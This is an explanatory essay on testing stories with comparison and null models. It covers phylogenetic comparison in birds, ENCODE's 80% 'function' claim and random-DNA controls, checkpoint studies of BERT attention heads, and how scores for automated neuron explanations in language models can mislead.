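Mammals, for example, feed their young milk and have three small bones in the middle ear. Thousands of living species have both traits and nearly all other animals have neither, but nobody concludes that one trait caused the other. In 2015, Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn pointed out that widely used tests for yes-or-no traits can show a strong correlation in such cases, even though they account for the family tree. In 2018, Josef Uyeda and colleagues extended the objection to measured traits and to independent contrasts, where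 one large ancient change can produce a single extreme contrast that determines the result.

The remedy is to look for repeated origins. Medina and colleagues did this with Australian birds by sampling each group that had independently become hosts, or stopped being hosts, along with its closest relatives. They took only four or five species each of thornbills and honeyeaters, because almost all species in these large groups are hosts and would otherwise have dominated the sample. Village weavers provide only two separate introductions, which is still better than one.

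A trait that arose once may still have the cause proposed in the story, but the evidence has to come from something other than a count of descendants. For the prinia, some of it comes from experiments, cited by Caves and colleagues, showing that the cuckoo finch's hosts use several features of an egg's appearance when they reject it.

### Attention heads that track grammar

Neural network researchers usually study the finished model, as the early naturalists studied the finished egg. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra argued that without a network's history "it is difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". She proposed that anyone who explains a feature of a trained model should also look for it in checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training.

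In her own work, for example, she and her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, and the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new inputs differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might instead have been an earlier stage that its models would have left with more training. The finished models were consistent with both explanations. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others escaped to the better cluster.

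Her main case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words that have been removed from a text. Like the models behind today's chatbots, it contains attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on every other word. In 2019 Clark and colleagues found that some heads seem to track grammar. If the missing word is "builds" in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head gives most weight to "bird", the verb's subject, and another gives most weight to "nests", its object. Nobody designed the heads to do this. The obvious story is that BERT relies on them to handle grammar. Voita and colleagues supported this story the same year by showing that deleting such heads did more damage than deleting others.

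Saphra points out that deletion can mislead in both directions. A head may have been useful early in training and then lost its role, like the human tailbone, while other parts of the network adjusted to its presence. Deleting it would disrupt those parts even if it no longer helped with grammar. Or deleting a head might do no harm, even though the model could never have learned grammar without it.

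Angelica Chen, Saphra and three colleagues therefore ran several kinds of test for their 2023 paper *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They started with 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. For each model, they measured how often the heads' attention picked out the grammatically linked word. They compared this measure with how well the model filled in missing words and with its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates grammatical sentences as more likely than ungrammatical ones. Saphra reports that neither correlated significantly with the attention measure.

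The result seems to count against the story, and these 25 models are better data points than 25 birds because none descends from another. But all 25 had developed the structure, and the differences between them may have been too small to matter. Similarly, a survey of adults who all ate well as children would not show that food affects height.

Next they retrained BERT three times and tracked it throughout training. About 20,000 steps in, the heads' grammatical score rose sharply, and the model's errors in filling in words fell sharply at the same time. Its BLiMP score jumped immediately after the grammatical score leveled off. This order is consistent with the change in the heads causing the BLiMP gain, but it might also appear if the model had learned something else, such as which words are verbs, that helped first the heads and then the BLiMP score.

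So they manipulated the supposed cause by altering the training objective to discourage attention between grammatically linked words in some runs and encourage it in others. When they suppressed the structure, the jump never happened and the model stayed poor at grammar throughout training. When they promoted it, both the structure and the improvement in grammar appeared earlier.

Promoting the structure made the model learn grammar sooner. This result matters because suppression might have hurt the model for an unrelated reason, since attention between a verb and its subject also carries useful information besides grammar. Such damage would not explain why promotion sped up learning. However, promotion did not make the model better in the long run, and briefly suppressing the structure at the start of training improved it. The experiments are good evidence that the structure helps BERT acquire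 grammar, but weaker evidence about how much the finished model still depends on it.

Other attractive stories have failed this kind of test. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Saphra recounts in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem obviously necessary for recognizing cats. Later work found that they were left over from an early phase of training.

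### Training histories since 2023

BERT is now a small, old model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, review in *Position* what researchers have since learned from training histories. The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly, at the same time as models get better at learning a task from examples in the prompt. The obvious story was that induction heads make this learning possible.

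Later studies kept the link between induction heads and learning from the prompt but complicated it. A model can lose the ability to learn from the prompt after an early stage of training. Large models also rely less on induction heads to perform a task as they memorize it in their weights. An explanation that was accurate at one checkpoint may therefore no longer be accurate at the last one.

Comparison also helps show how detailed an explanation should be. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms were consistent, but the components that carried them out kept changing. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of detail, since it may describe an accident of one model. In other settings, even the general mechanism varies from run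 to run. Li and colleagues used such variation in 2025 by training hundreds of small models and checking which attention patterns went with which behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

An average can hide sudden jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues found in 2026 that a smooth curve of overall error can conceal abrupt gains in particular skills, which appear only when researchers separate the data by type. The lack of a visible jump is therefore not good evidence that a structure and a skill are unconnected.

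Not everyone thinks this work is worth the trouble. Some engineers are satisfied if systems keep improving, and some safety researchers argue that they have to fix harmful behavior now, whether or not they know where it came from. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that those made without understanding the behavior tend to fail in new conditions. Some claims also need no history. The Gradient acknowledges that a researcher can establish from a finished model alone that a neuron responds to French text. History matters when the claim is about why the neuron is there or what the model needs it for.

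The more serious obstacle is lack of access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints, and that outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model. So for the most widely used models, outside researchers usually have to compare finished products, many of which are related.

### When the models are relatives

Developers often fine-tune an existing base model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Models fine-tuned from the same base share an origin. Suppose eight shops each run a chatbot. Four are fine-tunes of base model A, whose training data included the politeness guide from the earlier example, and all four refuse rude customers. The other four are fine-tunes of base model B, whose training data did not include the guide, and none of them refuses rude customers. An explainer concludes that the guide caused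 the refusals.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, seems to support this. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight chatbots refuse rude customers, and only two of them split the chatbots perfectly by family. The probability of a perfect split by chance is therefore 2 in 70, or about 0.03, which would count as significant in most journals.

But the test assumes eight independent chatbots. The four fine-tunes of A may all have inherited the behavior from A, and A and B probably differ in many ways besides the guide. Within each family, the chatbots do not differ in either the supposed cause or the behavior, so only the comparison between A and B contains information about the link between them. Adding a hundred more fine-tunes of each would make the p-value tiny, but there would still be only one informative comparison, as with milk and ear bones.

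Better evidence would come from independent pairs of base models, with the two models in each pair as similar as possible except that only one had seen the guide. If the guide made no difference, each pair that differed would be equally likely to differ in either direction. Five pairs that all differed in the same direction would give a two-sided p-value of 2 in 32, or about 0.06, and six would give 2 in 64, or about 0.03. It would therefore take twelve separately trained base models to reach the p-value that the eight chatbots seemed to give.

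Even separately trained models may not be fully independent. Developers train on many of the same web pages, and some also train on text that other models wrote, so a habit can pass between families much as neighboring languages borrow from each other. A family tree of fine-tunes would not show this borrowing.

The engineers have an easier option if they can train models themselves. They could take twenty copies of base B, choose ten at random, and fine-tune those ten with the guide and the other ten with a different document of the same length. The shared ancestor no longer biases the comparison, because it is the same for both groups and chance decided which copies got the guide. The result would apply to base B, and the engineers would have to repeat the experiment on other bases to learn whether the guide has the same effect there.

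## Function in the human genome: testing a story against a null model

Comparing related cases is little help when there is only one case to explain, but a null model can still show what would happen without the supposed cause. For example, one of the largest projects in biology did not check how useless DNA would behave before announcing that most of the human genome had a function.

In September 2012, more than 400 scientists in the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project published 30 coordinated papers on the activity of human DNA. Their headline finding was that about 80% of the genome is functional. Only about 1.2% codes for proteins, and many biologists had long thought that most of the rest was junk, meaning DNA that does nothing for the organism.

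### What ENCODE measured

The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein, or showed a "reproducible biochemical signature", such as a protein attached to it. The researchers combined 1,640 sets of data from 147 types of cell. Some kind of activity turned up in at least one type of cell for 80.4% of the genome. The main kinds overlap:

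| Activity | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Cells copy the DNA into RNA | 62% |
| The proteins that the DNA winds around carry certain chemical marks | 56.1% |
| The DNA is loosely packed, so an enzyme can cut it | 15.2% |
| Regulatory or similar proteins attach to the region | 8.1% |

The largest class is the least informative. A cell copies a whole gene into RNA and then cuts out long stretches called introns, most of which it discards. In *ENCODE my own thoughts* (2012), Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, pointed out that genes with their introns already cover 60% of the genome, so a total of 80% is unsurprising.

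Birney also gave a much smaller figure, 20%. Exons (the parts of genes left after the introns are removed) and the exact spots where proteins touch the DNA add up to 9% of the genome. He thought the project had found at most half of these elements, which would make the full figure 18%, and he rounded it up to 20%. Birney had wanted to publicize both numbers, but most listeners wouldn't have had the patience for an explanation of the gap between them. The team chose 80% because it included everyone's experiments and conveyed a genome "alive with activity".

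"Biochemical activity" was then reported as "function" in the ordinary sense. National Geographic's *ENCODE the rough guide to the human genome* said the DNA was not junk, and quoted Tom Gingeras, a senior ENCODE scientist, as saying that almost every nucleotide (a single letter of DNA) has "a function of some sort or another". The data fit the story that cells act on this DNA because it is useful, but they also fit the story that cells act on nearly any DNA.

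### Why useless DNA might be active

Proteins that activate genes bind to short DNA sequences, which also occur by chance. If the four letters of DNA are equally common, a particular seven-letter sequence appears about once in every 4⁷ = 16,384 positions, or once in about 8,200 if the protein can bind to either strand. A random genome of three billion letters would contain roughly 370,000 copies, counting both strands. *A unified model for yeast transcript definition* makes a similar estimate for three yeast proteins, which need seven, seven and nine particular letters but tolerate some mismatches. Random DNA should contain a site for at least one of them about every 2,000 letters.

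There were also older reasons to doubt the 80%. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports mathematical models in which at least 85% to 90% of the genome cannot be critical to health, because if more of it were, mutations would have driven humans extinct. Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, told the magazine that the genome looked like "a glorious mess". Comparing species also suggests that not every stretch of DNA is useful, since an onion has five times as much DNA as a human and a lungfish thirty times as much.

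### Neutral evolution as a null model

Kimura's neutral theory gives an exact prediction for DNA that does nothing. A population of *N* animals carries 2*N* copies of each stretch of DNA. If a new mutation makes no difference to survival or reproduction, the copy carrying it is as likely as any other to be the ancestor of all later copies, so the mutation has a 1 in 2*N* chance of spreading to the whole population. With a mutation rate of μ per copy, 2*N*μ new mutations arise each generation. The number of these that will eventually spread is therefore 2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ.

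The population size cancels out, so useless DNA should change at the mutation rate. If DNA changes more slowly than that, selection is probably removing harmful mutations from it, which means that it does something useful. The ENCODE paper itself cites estimates that selection preserves 3% to 8% of the genome, and Birney favored estimates of 10% to 15%.

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used the neutral theory to look for the opposite effect, selection in favor of new mutations. They compared the gene *Adh*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three species of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Some mutations in a gene change the protein, and others, called synonymous, leave it the same. McDonald and Kreitman counted both kinds among the fixed differences, where all the sampled flies of one species differ from those of another, and among the polymorphisms, where flies of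 the same species differ:

| | Changes the protein | Synonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences | 7 | 17 |
| Polymorphisms | 2 | 42 |

If all these mutations are neutral, the two rows should have the same proportions, because fixed differences start out as polymorphisms. Strongly harmful mutations vanish too soon to add much to either row. A helpful mutation spreads quickly, so it seldom appears in a sample as a polymorphism, but it ends up among the fixed differences.

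Within species there was one protein change for every 21 synonymous ones. At that rate, the 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with about 0.8 protein changes, but there were seven. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.007 for an excess at least this large, so the neutral explanation looks poor. As a rough estimate, selection fixed six of the seven.

The synonymous mutations make a good null because they arose in the same gene, in the same flies, over the same period. But rejecting the null does not show which six changes selection favored, or why. A claim that they helped the flies live on fermenting fruit needs separate evidence. The result could also arise without adaptation. If the flies' ancestors lived in much smaller populations, slightly harmful protein changes could have spread by chance, while selection removes similar changes from today's larger populations.

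A failure to reject the null would not have shown that selection was absent, either. With half as much data in nearly the same proportions (3 and 8 fixed differences, 1 and 21 polymorphisms), the probability rises to about 0.10, and most journals would call the result insignificant, even though the flies' history would be the same.

### Random DNA in living cells

ENCODE measured activity, so it needed a null model for activity. Eddy, who criticized the publicity around the results in *The ENCODE project* (2013), proposed one called the Random Genome Project. Researchers would put millions of letters of random DNA into a cell, take the same measurements and see how much of the random DNA looked functional.

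In *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013), the biologist Mike White describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues placed short pieces of DNA next to a gene whose output they could measure. They tested about 2,000 pieces from a real genome and 1,300 random ones made by scrambling genomic sequences. Most of the random pieces reproducibly changed the gene's output. If any reproducible effect counted as function, most random DNA would be functional.

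The first test on a long sequence in mammalian cells came a decade later. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) built a backwards copy of about 101,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1*. Reversal destroys the gene and its switches but keeps the proportions of the letters and the pattern of repeats. They put the forward and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

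Yeast cells copied both versions into RNA, from about three times as many starting points per 100,000 letters as in their own genome. Some of these starting points could also turn on a real gene. When the researchers inserted a gene for making the nutrient histidine at eight of them, the yeast grew without histidine in its food.

In the mouse cells, the forward gene worked normally, but the reversed version produced almost no RNA. The researchers found zero to four fragments from it, compared with a typical 10 to 30 from equally long stretches of the mouse genome that contain no genes. A computer search had found 19,782 possible binding sites for mouse proteins in the reversed DNA, not many fewer than the 24,578 in the forward version. Chance binding sites were evidently not enough to start transcription in these cells, which is a problem for the simplest version of the critics' argument.

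The null had a flaw, however. Mammalian DNA contains few places where a C comes directly before a G, and cells tend to shut down regions rich in these CG pairs. Reversing the sequence turned every GC into a CG, which raised the number of CGs from 1,202 to 4,499. This excess, rather than the loss of evolved switches, might have caused the silence. So Camellato and colleagues built a third version, deleting one letter from every CG. The chemical mark of active shutdown disappeared, but the DNA stayed silent.

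A bigger difficulty is that the sequence is short. Eddy discussed the results in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes* (2024), and later researchers cite him for the criticism that 100,000 letters are too few to set a baseline for a whole genome. If random DNA averaged one starting point per 100,000 letters, scattered independently, a stretch of that length would have none 37% of the time.

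A much longer test uses human cells into which a Japanese group had introduced 35 million letters of thale cress DNA, about 40% of the plant's genome. Plants and animals diverged so long ago that the plant's switches should have little effect in a human cell. In *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), on his blog Sandwalk, the biochemist Larry Moran quotes an early result from Brett Adey and Austen Ganley in Auckland. They found that the plant's non-coding DNA had about 80% as many transcription starting points per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA. Moran concludes that almost all the activity ENCODE recorded is noise.

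The researchers themselves are more cautious. In *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome* (2026), Ganley, Adey and colleagues report that human cells copy the plant DNA into RNA mostly from sites unrelated to plant genes, as expected if the copying were noise. But the cells copy plant DNA more sparsely than human DNA, especially when counting only RNA with the tail that cells add to most finished messenger RNAs. The researchers call human transcription "a mix of background noise and function".

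Plant DNA is also a better null for some activities than for others. The introns that the human cells cut out of the plant RNA were mostly the plant's own, so the cells evidently recognize some of the plant's signals. Plant DNA is therefore a weaker control for splicing, because it still contains some of the signals that the control should remove.

### Which random genome?

A null should share everything with the target except the supposed cause. The Auckland group showed how much depends on this in a second study, which used a computer model. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, scrambled the whole human genome in several ways and asked Puffin-D, a neural network trained on human data, to predict where transcription would start:

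| Version of the genome | Predicted starting points | Share of the real genome's |
|---|---|---|
| Real sequence | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled within 100-letter windows, keeping neighboring pairs | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled within 100,000-letter segments, keeping neighboring pairs | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Single letters shuffled within 100-letter windows | 8,498 | 0.4% |
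| Single letters shuffled within 100,000-letter segments | 101 | 0.004% |

All five nulls have fewer starting points than the real genome, but their counts differ by a factor of about 5,000, and it is hard to say which null is right. The switches of many real genes are rich in C and G, so a shuffle that preserves the local mix of letters may also preserve something that selection produced. A more thorough shuffle avoids this but erases patterns that came from mutation alone. Researchers who compare a trained neural network with one whose weights are random face a similar choice about what to leave intact.

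The predictions may also be wrong. Puffin-D's total for the real genome is close to the measured one, and it correctly predicted no transcription in Camellato and colleagues' two reversed sequences. But its predicted clusters of starting points in the reversed genome are about 66,000 letters apart on average, so at least a fifth of stretches as long as those two sequences would contain no cluster anyway. The plant experiment is a direct measurement, and its early figure of 80% is far from 23%, although the two studies used different DNA and counted different things.

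Even if the model is right, the excess in the real genome might not be functional. Adey and colleagues suggest that selection might favor some of the RNA, or the act of copying, but also that mutation might tend to produce sequences where copying can start. Rejecting the hypothesis of random noise doesn't rule out either explanation.

### ENCODE's defense and the meaning of "function"

Birney disliked the phrase "biological noise" because the events ENCODE recorded recur reliably in the same cell types. He preferred to call events that are not under selection "biologically neutral". This is a fair correction to the vocabulary, but White's random sequences also had reproducible effects.

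ENCODE's better evidence came from comparisons with controls. Regulatory proteins leave many of their possible binding sites empty, so the researchers could compare occupied sites with empty ones of equivalent sequence. The occupied sites had changed less over mammalian evolution and varied less among living people. The researchers also looked at DNA found only in primates and saw signs of recent selection against mutations in the active parts. These results are averages over many sites, so a minority of useful sites could produce them. The ENCODE paper claimed only that selection was acting on at least some of these regions, and said others were probably neutral.

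The rest of the argument is largely about what the word means. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, who complain that genomics is full of just-so stories, separate three senses:

- A **causal-role function** is any effect that a part has on the system around it, whether or not it helps the organism.

- A **maintenance function** is an effect that selection now preserves, by removing mutations that damage it.

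- An **origin function** is an effect for which selection built the part in the first place.

Selection can preserve a feature that was never an improvement. In some strains of the mold *Neurospora*, a piece of RNA cuts itself out of a longer molecule without help. In others, an unrelated protein happened to stick to the RNA and hold it steady. Mutations that would otherwise have ruined the cutting then did no harm, and some spread by chance. Those strains now need the protein, so selection preserves its help, even though the RNA cut itself out just as well before the protein was involved.

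ENCODE's 80% figure counts causal roles at most. Linquist and colleagues object that the project never showed that deleting most of these elements would affect survival or reproduction, which readers needed to know before giving up the idea of junk DNA. Defenders reply that medicine has other needs. In *The role of purifying selection*, Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) quote Germain and colleagues (2014), who interpret the claim to mean that 80% of the genome probably has a causal role in something "relevant to biomedical research". Brunet and colleagues accept this interpretation for medical purposes. Birney made a similar point with an example from his colleague Paul Flicek, that the shape of the nose may not be under selection but is still a real trait with causes in the genome.

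ENCODE's later definitions are narrower. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", and *Perspectives on ENCODE* presents function as a hypothesis, describing "candidate" elements that "may serve functional roles".

### Which hypothesis should be the default

Linquist and colleagues want biologists to assume that a piece of DNA has no effect on fitness until there is evidence that it does. This reverses Mayr's advice to try explaining a trait by selection first. A good argument for this assumption is that mutation and copying errors constantly produce new DNA sequences, whether or not the organism needs them. The usual objection is that some kinds of function are easier to find evidence for than others. For example, RNA that works without making a protein may tolerate many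 mutations, so it could be useful without looking conserved.

Population geneticists also disagree about what the null model should contain. Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued in 2018 that strict neutrality is a poor null model because selection affects so much of the genome, including neutral sites near selected ones. Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that the neutral theory had always allowed for the removal of harmful mutations, and that a sensible null model combines this with chance and the history of population sizes. Such a model would account for the changes in fly population size that complicate the *Adh* result. It is probably the better choice, although it is harder to build and easier to fit to almost any data.

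Whichever default biologists choose, failing to reject it does not prove that DNA is useless. A working switch can have the same short sequence as a chance binding site, and would then look the same as noise in ENCODE's measurements. Deleting the switch and watching the animal is a better test, but it can miss small effects. In a population of *N* animals, a mutation with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading, which exceeds the neutral chance of 1 in 2*N* once *s* is larger than 1/(4*N*). For a population of 10,000, that threshold is an advantage of 0.0025%, which is far too small to notice in laboratory mice.

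## Explanations of single neurons and what their scores measure

ENCODE found that cells act on most of their DNA, but this did not show what the DNA was for. The neurons of a language model raise a similar problem. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. People can usually find something in common among the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Language models now write explanations this way for many thousands of neurons at a time, and a model usually scores the explanations too. A high score is good evidence only if a wrong explanation would have scored lower.

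### How GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), published an influential method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded a neuron's activations.

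2. GPT-4 looked at the 20 texts that activated the neuron most and wrote a short explanation of what it responds to.

3. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The team called this simulation.

4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron responds to citrus fruit. On "They drank cold orange juice" its activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. From the explanation "citrus fruit", GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. From the explanation "cold things", it predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation is −0.32. Comparing predictions with activations is a better test than the one the shop's engineers used on their refund log, where a second model only rated how well the explanation fitted.

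Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain nothing to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron.

The results were modest. OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the paper, reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. The team raised it to 0.718 by searching for weighted combinations of neurons that better matched their explanations, so they were adjusting the target to suit the explanation. Explainers have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers kept much of the method.

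OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations describe a correlation between text and a neuron's activations, so they might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also leave out what the neuron does to the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that responds to periods might prepare the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. To address this, OpenAI proposed a score that replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. But this took a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation between real and predicted activations, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

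### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scores that take less compute, and two of them are now widely used. Researchers mostly apply them to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features out of many.

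In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and a text, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In **fuzzing**, some of the tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they match the explanation. Items in which the feature is active are positives, and the rest are negatives. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. A scorer that always answers "yes" therefore gets 0.5, however many positives there are.

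Some researchers interpret these scores generously. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and takes them to indicate that "most of the generated explanations are faithful". But a poor explanation can also score 0.75, which weakens this inference.

### One neuron, three explanations

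An early warning came from researchers who wrote their explanations by hand. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those in which characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

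Each explanation looked convincing on its own dataset, and more Quora questions would only have made the first explanation more convincing. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also had two null models. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
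|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Strongest for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons in the layer. These mixes produced patterns as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit with its own meaning. The random sentences show that the annotators were not just imagining the patterns, although at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

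Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Datasets also cover different parts of the range of possible sentences, so their extremes differ.

Using more varied text is an obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because it uses text from many datasets and studies only neurons that promote a particular next token. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

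### Two tests of GPT-4's best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They first checked each explanation's predictions by having another model write sentences containing examples of what the explanation described, and by searching a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron.

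The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the passages that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when explanations were paired with random neurons. GPT-4's explanations were therefore much better than randomly paired ones, but much worse than a score of 0.8 suggests.

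Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, but the top-and-random score reflects the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the explanation can get a perfect score the other 95% of the time.

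Many of the explanations were also vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether an explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items" predicts a response to cheese, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

The second test was counterfactual. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with the ones they have on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests with units of measurement, verb tenses and capital cities, and replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. They had more effect than random neurons only on numbers, and that effect was still weak.

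This test goes beyond what Bills and colleagues had claimed, since an explanation of what activates a neuron may be correct even if the neuron has little effect on the output. But it was possible to pass the test. The effects were much larger when the researchers chose neurons by measuring how closely their activity followed the concept. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task they tried, so part of the problem may be that a neuron is too small a unit to explain.

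### Which scores notice a bad explanation

The "2000 and 2001" problem affects many scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates it with a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so a score based on recall alone doesn't distinguish "animal" from "pet". Precision alone doesn't distinguish "dog" from "pet" either, since every picture of a dog activates the neuron and "dog" therefore has perfect precision.

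The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct list of the inputs that an explanation covers. The first removes half of the list at random, which makes the explanation too narrow, and the second doubles the list with random inputs, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tested, five passed both checks: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two others.

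Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, failed the second check. On real neurons, it fell noticeably in only about 54% of cases, because most concepts are rare. Suppose the citrus neuron responds to 10 texts in 10,000, and an explanation covers those 10 and 10 others. The explanation is right about all the positives and 99.9% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is still 99.95%, but its F1 score drops from 1 to 0.67.

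Correlation passed both checks on an ordinary sample of inputs, but failed the second on a top-and-random sample. Half of the inputs in such a sample activate the neuron strongly, and the random half is too small to contain many of the inputs that a broad explanation gets wrong. This helps explain why high-scoring explanations did so poorly in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

A score can pass the checks and still be unreliable, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, and a score that fails them may still be useful alongside another. The better scores can also be expensive to measure. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated that having people label enough images to measure one explanation's correlation exactly would cost about $600. They cut the cost by a factor of about 150, largely by showing people the images that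 would affect the result most.

A method may also choose a different explanation for the same neuron when it is run on a different sample of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on neurons in an image classifier. They made 100 versions of a dataset by randomly drawing images from it, with repeats allowed, and ran the explanation method on each. They reported the smallest set of concepts that accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs, rather than a single explanation. One method gave fairly stable, concrete answers, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" for a visual neuron.

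They also proved a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin. If the right concept is missing, the method may return the same wrong answer 100 times. Resampling would not have exposed the BERT illusion either, because every resample would still consist of Quora questions. Stability across resamples is therefore a weaker test than agreement between different datasets.

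### Passing the test without the explanation

A scorer might also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint from December 2026, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features. A typical test has 20 positives and 5 negatives. Here is a smaller invented one for the citrus neuron, with the marked words in bold:

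| Item | Text | Active words | Marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They drank cold **orange** juice | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | She squeezed a **lemon** over fish | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | He planted a **lime** tree | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | The **train** was late **again** | 0 | 2 | No |
| 5 | Her **brother** plays the **violin** | 0 | 2 | No |

In a positive, the software marks each word whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. "Orange" has an activation of 8 and "juice" only 2, so the software marks only "orange". A negative has no active words, so the software marks some at random. It marks as many as the average number of active words in the positives, including weak ones such as "juice", rounded up, which is two here.

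A rule that answers "no" when an item has two marks and "yes" otherwise gets all five right. It would do so even if the explanation were "legal terms". A scorer that relied on that explanation would answer "no" every time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

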